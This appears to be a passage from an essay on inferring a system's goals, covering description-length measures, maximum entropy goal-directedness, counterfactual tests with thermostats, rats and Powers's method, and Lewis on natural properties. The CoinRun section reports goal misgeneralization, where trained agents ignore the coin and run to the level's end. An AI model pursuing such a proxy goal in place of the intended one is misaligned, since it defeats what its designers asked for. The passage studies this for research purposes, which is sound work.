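Now suppose the mouse turned towards the cheese 80 times. If both people expect this to happen 80% of the time, the best possible code uses about 0.32 bits for each turn towards the cheese and 2.32 bits for each turn away, or about 72 bits in all. The sender also has to state the goal. Picking one goal from about 32,000 equally likely ones takes 15 bits, which brings the total to 87.

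| Attribution | Bits to state it | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wants the cheese and turns the right way 80% of the time | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| Wants to avoid the cheese and turns the wrong way 80% of the time | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| Wants to do exactly this | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Saying "It wants to do exactly this" saves nothing, because the sender has to list all 100 choices to state the goal. The cheese goal saves more as the record grows. Over 1,000 choices at the same rate, it would save about 278 bits and still take only 15 bits to state.

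The two middle rows tie, so we can't tell by counting bits whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it and keeps choosing the wrong turns. Counting bits also does little to distinguish wanting cheese from wanting something yellow if the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, because the two goals predict the same turns and only the lengths of their statements could differ.

Someone who knew the mouse's whole mechanism would not have to treat the 20 exceptions as noise. If the mouse turned away from the cheese at every fifth junction, one short rule would replace the list of exceptions. So for a fully known network, we have to compare the length of a goal-based description with that of the shortest direct description of the policy.

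### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare these two kinds of description. They call a system a *device* if an observer describes it directly, by its response to each input, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions. Each bit that the agent descriptions save doubles the odds that the system is an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A network that plays Go is much more clearly an agent, because its weights are an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to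 win at Go" is short.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, and each is assigned one of four moves, so a complete table of responses takes 48 bits. An agent knows the grid and wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best step with some fixed probability and another step otherwise, and the method averages over all such probabilities. The results, converted into bits, were as follows.

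| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Followed the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

When the triangle takes a direct route to a balloon, the method gives odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 that it is an agent. The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two kinds of description, agent and device. Recording the steps without any theory, at two bits each, would take 200 bits. Both descriptions were longer than that, yet the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

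The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer allows. "Follow the walls" was not among the four goals, so the wall-follower could not score well as an agent. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. Describing its path took 93 bits if it was treated as a device, 133 as an agent with a single goal, and 44 as an agent that could change its goal. The observer would therefore attribute the same path to a device or an agent depending on whether it allowed goals to change.

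Fixing the planner does not always determine whether a system seeks or avoids something. Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate from 0 to 100%, so their formula gives a description length of about 75.5 bits for the mouse's 100 choices, whether the assumed goal is to get the cheese or to avoid it.

*Goals and short descriptions* starts from the fact that most tables of responses have no description much shorter than the table itself. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a behaviour that follows from a short goal is unusual. But "always move up" is also an unusually short description, and few people would call that behaviour goal-directed. A short description is evidence of a goal only if it is short because it states the goal.

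### Goals as explanations of a structure

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' rule to a system's physical structure instead of a record of its behaviour. The setting is a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, where a structure is simply a pattern of cells. To say that a structure has a utility function *u* is to suppose that someone chose the structure in order to maximise *u*:

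P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick this structure. It is low if many other structures would serve *u* equally well. For example, almost any structure increases entropy, so the fact that one does is poor evidence that increasing entropy is its goal.

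Suppose specifying the structure takes 60 bits. A utility function that scores everything equally might take only 2 bits, but a chooser with no preferences could have picked any of the 2⁶⁰ possible structures, so this explanation takes 62 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly this structure makes the choice certain, but takes about 60 bits to state. An ordinary goal might take 10 bits and have a billion equally good structures, so specifying this one takes about 30 more. The total is about 40 bits, 20 fewer than for the tailored goal, which makes the ordinary goal about a million times more probable.

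Oesterheld calls the prior probabilities "ultimately subjective" and denies that a structure has an actual utility function for the calculation to discover. The method is meant to work out how well a world satisfies everyone's preferences, so it averages over all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and does not have to pick one. This use of the calculation is compatible with the strong conclusion that there is no fact about which objective a system has.

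### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much a particular goal helps to predict a system's decisions. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The observer first chooses which variables are decisions and which utility function *U* to test. For each average utility that a system could achieve, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does by *U*. For a single decision, these model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system picks better options. MEG is the score of whichever model policy *m* predicts best:

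MEG = max over *m* of the expected value of Σ [log *m*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

The sum is over the decisions, *n* is the number of options at each decision, and the expected value is over what the system actually does. The second term subtracts the score of random guessing.

In their example, a mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of β is log 2, which gives odds of 2 to ½, or 4 to 1. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, and 0.19 converts to about 0.28 bits per choice, the same saving of 28 bits per 100 choices as before.

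A policy that thwarts a goal scores as highly on this measure as one that pursues it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than random would remove the symmetry. But the observer would then be assuming that systems promote what they want, which is in doubt for a robot with crossed wires.

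Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does not count the length of the goal's description, so it needs another way to exclude trivial goals. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a goal about its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer measure goals over variables that exclude those actions. They say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

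Even among other variables, the measure tends to give higher scores to those nearer the system's decisions. If those decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system's score for the intermediate variables is provably at least as high as its score for the target. For example, if a heater affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, its controller scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort. A high score for temperature therefore cannot show that temperature is the final goal and comfort only a side effect.

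"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. One experiment used policies that were optimal for a known reward and varied the goal region's length from one to four squares. A longer goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four.

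The same experiment also used a small neural network to search for whichever utility function over squares predicted best. The functions it found scored between 32 and 36. With four goal squares, the score was 35.4, nearly twice that of the reward for which the policy was optimal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better. The method was working as intended, but the best-predicting objective was narrower than the one used to compute the policy, so we can't assume that the objective that predicts best is the real one.

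The search can also miss the best answer. With one goal square, it should have found a utility function that scored at least 37.8, the score of the true reward, but the one it found scored 34.3. The observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for large systems. Rajcic and Søgaard also question how the measure treats goals that the agent cannot influence.

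MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's algorithm might show which variables to test, and they hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's internal states as inputs. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* gives more weight to a network's internals and proposes interventions to find mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

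### Charging for computation

A general problem is that, if descriptions can be any computer program and only their length counts, a device description may itself contain a planner. Adding the planner's code to any agent description turns it into a device description, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that code. The Go network seems to need a long direct description, but "search for the moves most likely to win" is a short program if running time doesn't matter.

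Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device programs for their running time. Agent descriptions would still not be penalised for planning time, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice, so that a 10-bit goal counts as 20 bits. They offer the factor of two only as an example, and nothing in the theory requires it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a definition of a policy's goal-directed intelligence, *g*. An observer attributes a goal and some beliefs to the policy, then looks for the simplest policy that would achieve that goal at least as well as the original, given those beliefs. The value of *g* is the complexity of that simplest policy minus the combined complexity of the goal and beliefs. The observer chooses the goal and beliefs that make *g* largest.

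For example, if a goal and beliefs take 1,000 bits to describe and no policy simpler than 50,000 bits does as well, *g* is at least 49,000. The goal of following one's own policy gives a *g* of about zero, because stating that goal takes as much information as stating the policy. Indifference to everything gives no higher a *g*, since the simplest possible policy satisfies it.

Kosoy adds penalties for the time and memory needed to prepare and run a program, so that a short but slow planner doesn't count as a simple policy. Someone has to decide how heavily to weigh these penalties against program length. Kosoy later concluded that a version that doesn't penalize computation also makes sense, because it allows beliefs so rich that no program can work out the perfect plan for them.

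Kosoy conjectured that very intelligent agents have well-defined goals, in the sense that if two goals both give an agent a high enough *g*, perfectly pursuing either one would also achieve nearly the best possible result for the other. Kosoy suspects that the original formal statement is false but that some version of it may hold. Even if a version is true, two different goals could both give the agent a high *g*. The choice between them would matter less to an observer trying to help the agent than to one trying to identify its goal.

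*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure called *telos*, after the Greek word for purpose. An agent's telos is the complexity of its behaviour, plus a small constant, minus the complexity of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. The second complexity includes the bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same utility function. A utility function that is always zero therefore has no advantage, because almost the whole behaviour would still have to be specified.

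The essay contrasts a paperclip-maximising AI with a pocket calculator. The AI has a simple goal but responds to obstacles in complicated ways, so its telos is enormous. The calculator's goal would be to answer each sum correctly, which is as complex as what it does, so its telos is about zero. The essay places humans somewhere between them and suggests that intelligence and telos can vary almost independently.

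But if the paperclip maximiser consists of a short planner and a short goal, those two programs are also a short description of its behaviour. Since this measure ignores running time, the maximiser's telos would be at most about the length of the planner, however ingenious its actions were. The measure also requires behaviour to be optimal, so a utility function for the mouse would have to reward each of its 20 turns away from the cheese, which would make those mistakes part of its goal.

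### What the restrictions assume

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that when both the planner and the goal can vary, degenerate attributions always have close to the shortest description. The methods above are consistent with that theorem because each adds a restriction.

| Proposal | What it fixes in advance | Can a goal tie with its reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | One kind of planner and, in the tests, four goals | Yes, when there are two options |
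| Oesterheld | A roughly rational chooser and a preference for simple goals | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | One family of planners and the variables that goals may concern | Yes |
| Kosoy | A goal simpler than any policy that serves it as well | No |
| *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* | Perfectly optimal behaviour and a preference for simple goals | No |

Fixing a planner or limiting the possible goals is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The three methods that exclude the reversed goal do so by assuming that the system is good at achieving its goal.

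Kosoy's definition excludes degenerate attributions by requiring a goal to be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it. This requirement is a reasonable judgement about what deserves to be called a goal. A limit on computation seems more like a fact about machines, since real ones have limited time and memory, but as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, it does not exclude degenerate attributions on its own.

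Physicists' trust in simplicity may suggest that such assumptions are unnecessary. Any history of the universe also has a degenerate explanation, with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, and this explanation is never much longer than the best one. But the real laws and initial conditions may be the shortest description, and the shortest way to write the degenerate law would then have to contain them. A network's real planner and goal could likewise be the shortest description of its policy. This is a good answer to the claim that simplicity must fail, but it does not show that simplicity succeeds. Physicists can also check their laws by setting up new initial conditions, whereas nobody has shown that a trained network divides naturally into a planner and a goal.

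*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* raises a different concern: the description that best predicts people's behavior may not identify the preferences we should help them satisfy. Suppose a woman gives to charity mainly when others are watching, and often to charities that do little good. "She wants to look generous" may be a shorter description of her behavior than "she wants to help the poor" with a list of lapses. Many people would accept the shorter account, but she might sincerely care about the poor and have complicated weaknesses. A friend who wanted to help her would need to know which account was true, even if both predicted the same donations.

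### The choice of language

Armstrong and Mindermann left open which languages are reasonable for measuring description length, and all these methods also have that problem. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two general programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the two languages and can be arbitrarily large.

For ordinary prediction, the choice of description language matters less as evidence accumulates. A language might make the true hypothesis 50 bits longer than a rival, but if the rival needs half a bit more to encode each observation, 100 observations make up the difference. Attributed objectives that lead to the same policy predict the same behaviour, so observations never change the difference between their total description lengths. If one language makes "wants cheese" three bits shorter than "wants something yellow"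 and another makes it three bits longer, people using the two languages will still disagree however much behaviour they observe in a maze where only the cheese is yellow.

Attempts to justify simplicity by its success face the same difficulty. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend learning methods that favour simple hypotheses against the argument that methods favouring complex ones would be equally efficient. They describe the methods that favour simplicity as a pragmatic basis for practical algorithms rather than a failed attempt to prove Occam's razor. The benefit of these methods is better prediction, which gives no reason to choose between two goals that predict exactly the same actions.

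## Changing the circumstances to tell objectives apart

Two goals that lead to the same actions in one maze may lead to different actions in another. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in a maze, an experimenter can replace it with white cheese in one arm and a lemon in the other. A mouse that wants cheese should now turn toward the cheese, and one that wants something yellow should turn toward the lemon. In a *counterfactual test* like this, the experimenter names two objectives, finds a circumstance in which they would lead to different actions, creates it and observes what the system does.

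### Ice on the thermostat

The household thermostat's switching is consistent with two objectives, keeping the room near 20°C and keeping the metal strip near the curve it has at 20°C. Both require the same switching as long as the strip is as warm as the room. An experimenter could separate them by packing ice around the strip when the room is at 22°C. Keeping the room near 20°C then requires leaving the heat off, while restoring the strip's curve requires turning it on. The cold strip bends until it touches the contact and starts the boiler, which keeps running even as the room passes 30°C.

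This counts against the room objective, but someone could say, as with a match held to the strip, that the device has misjudged the temperature. The experimenter cannot correct the supposed mistake and try again, because the strip is the device's only source of information about the room.

Another test separates the strip objective from the objective of keeping the contact open. The experimenter removes the ice and slides a piece of card between the strip and the contact. When the room cools to 15°C, the strip presses against the card and the boiler stays off. This result fits the objective of keeping the contact open, but not that of returning the strip to its 20°C curve. A defender of the strip objective could reply that the device wants heat but is unable to turn it on. This explanation relies on a lack of ability, whereas the ice result left room for a false belief.

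### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers developed a theory in which organisms act to keep certain perceived quantities at chosen values, much as a thermostat does. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) describes the theory's main method, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, then does something that should change it. If the variable changes as expected, the system is not controlling it. If it hardly changes because the system counteracts the disturbance, the guess may be right. The experimenter tries other disturbances until satisfied that none has much effect, and even then the conclusion is tentative.

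Marken gives the example of a beaver that builds a dam and might be trying to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could play that sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the result is consistent with that guess. Nobody had carried out the full test on beavers when Marken wrote, though some observations suggested that they do control the noise.

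Marken gives room temperature as the variable a thermostat controls, but also holds that control systems really control their own sensory input. Putting ice on the thermostat's temperature-sensing strip shows that the two can differ, because room temperature then fails the test for a controlled variable, although it passes when someone opens a window.

The method works only if someone thinks of the right variable. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on a rubber band with a knot in the middle. The person on the right moved freely, while the person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot. The left-hand pen happened to trace something like two kangaroos boxing. None of the 102 people in the first study guessed the instruction, and many thought the person on the left was drawing a picture. Asking viewers to watch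 the knot barely helped in a later study, where 5 of 40 answered correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen.

Some viewers thought the instruction was to do the opposite of the other person. They were wrong, but following that instruction would produce nearly the same movements as trying to keep the knot over the dot, because the knot stays still only if the pens mirror each other. An experimenter could separate the two goals by making one side of the band stiffer. Mirroring would then let the knot drift, so someone trying to keep it over the dot would have to move differently.

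### Rats that no longer want the food

Experimenters can also leave the surroundings alone and change how much the animal values an outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whatever they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the earned food pressed less.

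The lever produced no food during this test, so the rat could not experience the unpleasant food as a result of pressing (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). A drop in pressing must therefore come from the rat's earlier learning that the lever produces this food, combined with its new dislike of the food. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing at the same rate, even though it would refuse the pellet if offered it.

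Whether a rat presses a lever for food or out of habit depends on its training. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when rats have continuous access to a working lever. In another procedure, the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, and rats were still pressing for the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. They formed a habit if every tone brought a reward, but not if only half did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once its reward is predictable.

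Habits can also turn back into goal-directed actions when the animal receives an unexpected reward or moves to a new place. This complicates the counterfactual test, because changing an animal's surroundings to find out whether it is pursuing a goal may make it start pursuing one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can use video games to run such tests on neural networks thousands of times. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agent still crossed the levels competently, but it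 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The agent might have been trying to reach the wall rather than to go right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The network also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who took the critic for the network's table of scored outcomes would have concluded that the agent's objective was to reach the wall, but the agent's movements contradict this. A component that scores situations therefore does not always show what the system's actions bring about.

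Another of their experiments separated colour from shape. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where the red line was in the way. Nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the way it learned.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if it had been in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and showed that agents could find coins anywhere in new levels if the coin had been placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training.

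A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why a success rate alone can mislead about what an agent is pursuing. With the coin in a new place, a standard agent collected it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it. Researchers have since varied the layouts of grid worlds in similar ways to test language-model agents.

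Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives may also fit. For example, the agent's objective might be to reach unseen parts of the level, which are also to the right. Each experiment compares only the objectives that someone has thought of.

### An experimenter who can rebuild the world

In theory, an experimenter can do much better than comparing a few guesses. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can choose what every action leads to and then see the agent's whole policy. They assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state and that the agent always acts optimally.

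The flat with a kitchen, a study and a hall illustrates their method. The experimenter first finds the best and worst rooms by offering the robot two rooms at a time and letting it choose which to stay in for ever. Suppose the study is best and the kitchen worst, with values of 1 and 0. The experimenter then estimates the hall's value by letting the robot choose between staying in the hall for ever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the study or the kitchen. A robot that values the hall at 0.6 will refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of the study but accept one with a 75% chance. These choices show that the hall's value is between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further gamble halves this range.

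The experimenter can test many rooms at once, so the number of experiments grows slowly with the number of rooms. For a building with 1,000 rooms, about 10 experiments would find the best room, 10 more would find the worst, and another 7 would give every room's value to within 1%.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also study mazes in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and it is unclear whether the agent also values another square, *y*. Rearranging the walls shows that it does, because the agent goes to *y* instead when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven.

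No experiment can rule out a rescaled version of the agent's reward, or the possibility that the agent is indifferent to every outcome. Amin and Singh reasonably treat rescaling as harmless, and they do not require their method to recognise an indifferent agent.

The assumption of optimal behaviour matters much more, because a robot with crossed wires would answer every question as if its preferences were reversed. The robot must also know what each new arrangement of the flat does. If it thought the gamble led to the hall, its choice would reveal nothing about how it valued the study.

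### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, the chance is 30%. Putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time would reverse these figures, and so would making the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about either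 change will start heading left.

Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse now gets the cheese with the same probability wherever it goes. If it knows this and no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Maximum entropy goal-directedness cannot show whether a heating controller's final goal is temperature or comfort, but this test could. A controller whose final goal was people's comfort would stop regulating the temperature if it learned that their comfort no longer depended on it, while one whose final goal was 20°C would continue.

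Under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind provably identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to alter how each variable works with the agents' knowledge. Abel and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes.

The definition makes it awkward to read goals from a finished mechanism, because the mechanism may not count as an agent by itself. If an engineer rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep turning it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They say the same about most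 networks trained by reinforcement learning, since retraining would produce a new policy but a network with frozen weights would generally go on as before.

That does not necessarily exclude every frozen network. A language model with fixed weights can change what it does if its prompt explains that a button now has a different effect. But the test result then depends on whether the network received and understood the explanation.

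### A medical AI and a second drug

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients as possible healthy. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how the results vary with blood pressure. The observer has to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure high.

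Suppose there are five equally common types of patient that nobody can tell apart in advance. The AI might have one of two models of how the treatments would work with the drug. The last two columns list the treatments that would make each type healthy.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
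| 2 | Low | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Low | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B under either model. With the drug, the first model predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, while the second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose with the drug.

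The observer can still put limits on the overall difference between A and B. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already high. B works for all of them, and A works for half, or 20% of all patients. The other 60% could respond in any way. If only A worked for them, A would be ahead by 40 percentage points overall, and if only B worked for them, B would be ahead by 80. The observer could rule out A only if its disadvantage among patients with already high blood pressure, here 20 points, were greater than the share of other patients, here 60%.

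Bellot and colleagues prove general limits of this kind. If the AI is told that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what the change is, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The limits also widen if the AI is pursuing its own measure of health instead of the one the observer recorded. They are still informative if the two measures are known to be closely related, but disappear if the relation is unknown.

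This creates a problem for counterfactual tests. Suppose the AI switched to A when patients took the drug. An observer who assumed it believed the first model would conclude that it had stopped trying to make patients healthy, while one who assumed it believed the second would conclude that its goal had not changed.

### When the whole policy is already known

Someone who knows a network's full mechanism does not need to run any of these experiments, because the policy already gives the network's response to every input, including an image of a level with the coin in a new place. The proofs that many objectives fit any deterministic policy apply to the whole policy, so they still hold after every possible test. A test provides a reason to look at certain responses, but those responses are evidence about goals only under assumptions about what the system knows and how well it acts.

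The corridor agent shows why those assumptions matter. Its behaviour fits both seeking the blue door and only avoiding the red one. Suppose an engineer alters the blue door so that one time in ten it sends the agent out through the red door instead. An agent that seeks the blue door should still go right, because a 90% chance of leaving through it is better than none, while an agent that only avoids the red door should walk back and forth until its ten steps run out.

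The network goes right, as would an agent that sought the blue door, or one that wanted to avoid the red door but did not know about the alteration. The network cannot detect the alteration, because its only input is the number of the square it is on, which stays the same when the door is altered. A second input that signalled the alteration would allow a fairer test, but the observer would still have to assume that the signal meant the same thing to the network as to the engineer.

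The same distinction applies to a mouse that has so far always gone to yellow cheese at the right-hand end of a maze.

| Rival to "it wants the cheese" | Possible test | Can the test eliminate it? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants something yellow | Offer white cheese and a lemon | Yes, if the mouse can tell them apart |
| It turns right out of habit | Move the cheese to the left | Yes, if the mouse knows where the cheese is |
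| It wants something that the cheese leads to | Break the link between them | Yes, if the mouse knows the link is broken |
| It wants a lemon and mistakes cheese for one | Offer both | Only if the observer can rule out the mistake |
| It wants to avoid cheese and always chooses badly | Any | No |
| It wants to do whatever its policy prescribes | Any | No |
| It is indifferent to everything | Any | No |

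Observers can sometimes check beliefs separately. If the mouse can learn to press one lever when it sees a lemon and another when it sees cheese, it is less likely to be mistaking one for the other. Such checks do not count against the claim that the mouse wants to avoid cheese and always chooses badly, because such a mouse could know exactly where the cheese is.

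## Adding natural properties or training history

No test can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it but always chooses badly. Some philosophers would decide between these descriptions using facts beyond the system's present mechanism. One proposal is to favor the objective that concerns more natural properties. Another is that a system's objective depends on why evolution, training or a designer gave it its mechanism.

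### Green and grue

In 1954, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a property called "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists among its examples of unnatural ones. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If that time is the end of 2030, every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, one first seen in 2031 will be blue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a time, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green".

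Hypotheses about objectives have rivals of the same kind. A mouse that seems to want cheese might instead want cheese until the end of 2030 and lemons after that. Someone who knew its whole mechanism could reject this rival if the mouse would still choose cheese when it knew the date had passed. It is harder to reject a rival that differs from wanting cheese only in things the mouse never detects.

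### Lewis's missing constraint

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proved that two rival interpretations of a person can both fit perfectly, and showed how to construct them. He had earlier insisted that if this were possible, some constraint on interpretation must be missing, and he now proposed one. This time he let the interpreter use the causal roles of the person's inner states, including how those states affect one another, so the proof applies to more than outward behaviour.

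Suppose someone posts a donation and will never learn how the charity spends it. These two interpretations give the donor opposite values.

| What the charity does | Kind donor: probability and value | Cruel donor: probability and value |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds a family | 90%, 10 | 10%, −10 |
| Buys weapons for a warlord | 10%, −10 | 90%, 10 |
| Expected value of donating | 8 | 8 |

If keeping the money is worth 0 in both cases, donating is the better choice under both interpretations. Lewis called two possible worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. An interpreter can swap the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds without changing what the person expects to observe or has reason to do. Unlike the mouse that always chooses badly, the cruel donor is perfectly rational. Lewis admitted his model of interpretation was very simplified, but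 he conjectured that a more realistic one would have the same problem.

The principle of charity excludes the cruel donor, because it requires interpreters to attribute reasonable beliefs and values. But interpreters need a standard for what is reasonable, and Lewis argued that the standard depends partly on *natural properties*. For him, a property is just a class of possible things, so grue is as much a property as green. Natural properties are the ones whose members really resemble one another, such as having a certain electric charge. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

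Lewis held that more natural properties are more *eligible* to be what a thought or desire is about. If nothing else decides the matter, a person wants a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. Eligibility applies to objects too. Lewis describes a cat called Bruce and a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. A mouse running from Bruce is usually also running from the chunk, but Bruce is a much more eligible object of the mouse's fear because he has a clear physical boundary.

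Lewis used the same idea to explain why someone doing arithmetic intends to add and not to follow Kripke's "quus". All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of following quus are not, so the interpreter assumes by default that the person intends to add. Someone could still intend to follow quus, for instance to tease philosophers, but the interpreter would need a positive reason to say so.

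On Lewis's view, the preference for natural properties is built into what it is to want something, because having a certain content consists partly in that content being eligible. He did not claim to have discovered that people happen to think about natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted talk of naturalness, while others think it has made metaphysics much worse.

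Even if Lewis is right, natural properties do not settle the disputes about simple devices. The corridor agent could be seeking the blue door or avoiding the red one, and neither door is more natural than the other. For the thermostat, Lewis's standard may favour the wrong answer, because it favours properties that are easier to define in physical terms. The curve of a metal strip is much easier to define that way than human comfort is, but a thermostat maker may care only about comfort.

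### When two observers must share a concept

Lewis assumed that some properties are objectively natural. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask when two observers can be sure of translating between their different concepts, partly to learn when an AI's internal concepts must match human ones.

A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its data but does not include among the things observed. Suppose Alice and Bob both study 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, in two batches of 500. They make exactly the same predictions about the rolls but may use different latents. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

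- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, one batch gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either batch alone is enough to work out the latent.

The die's bias meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately. If Alice and Bob had only one roll each, the bias would still mediate between the rolls, but neither of them could determine it from their own roll. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

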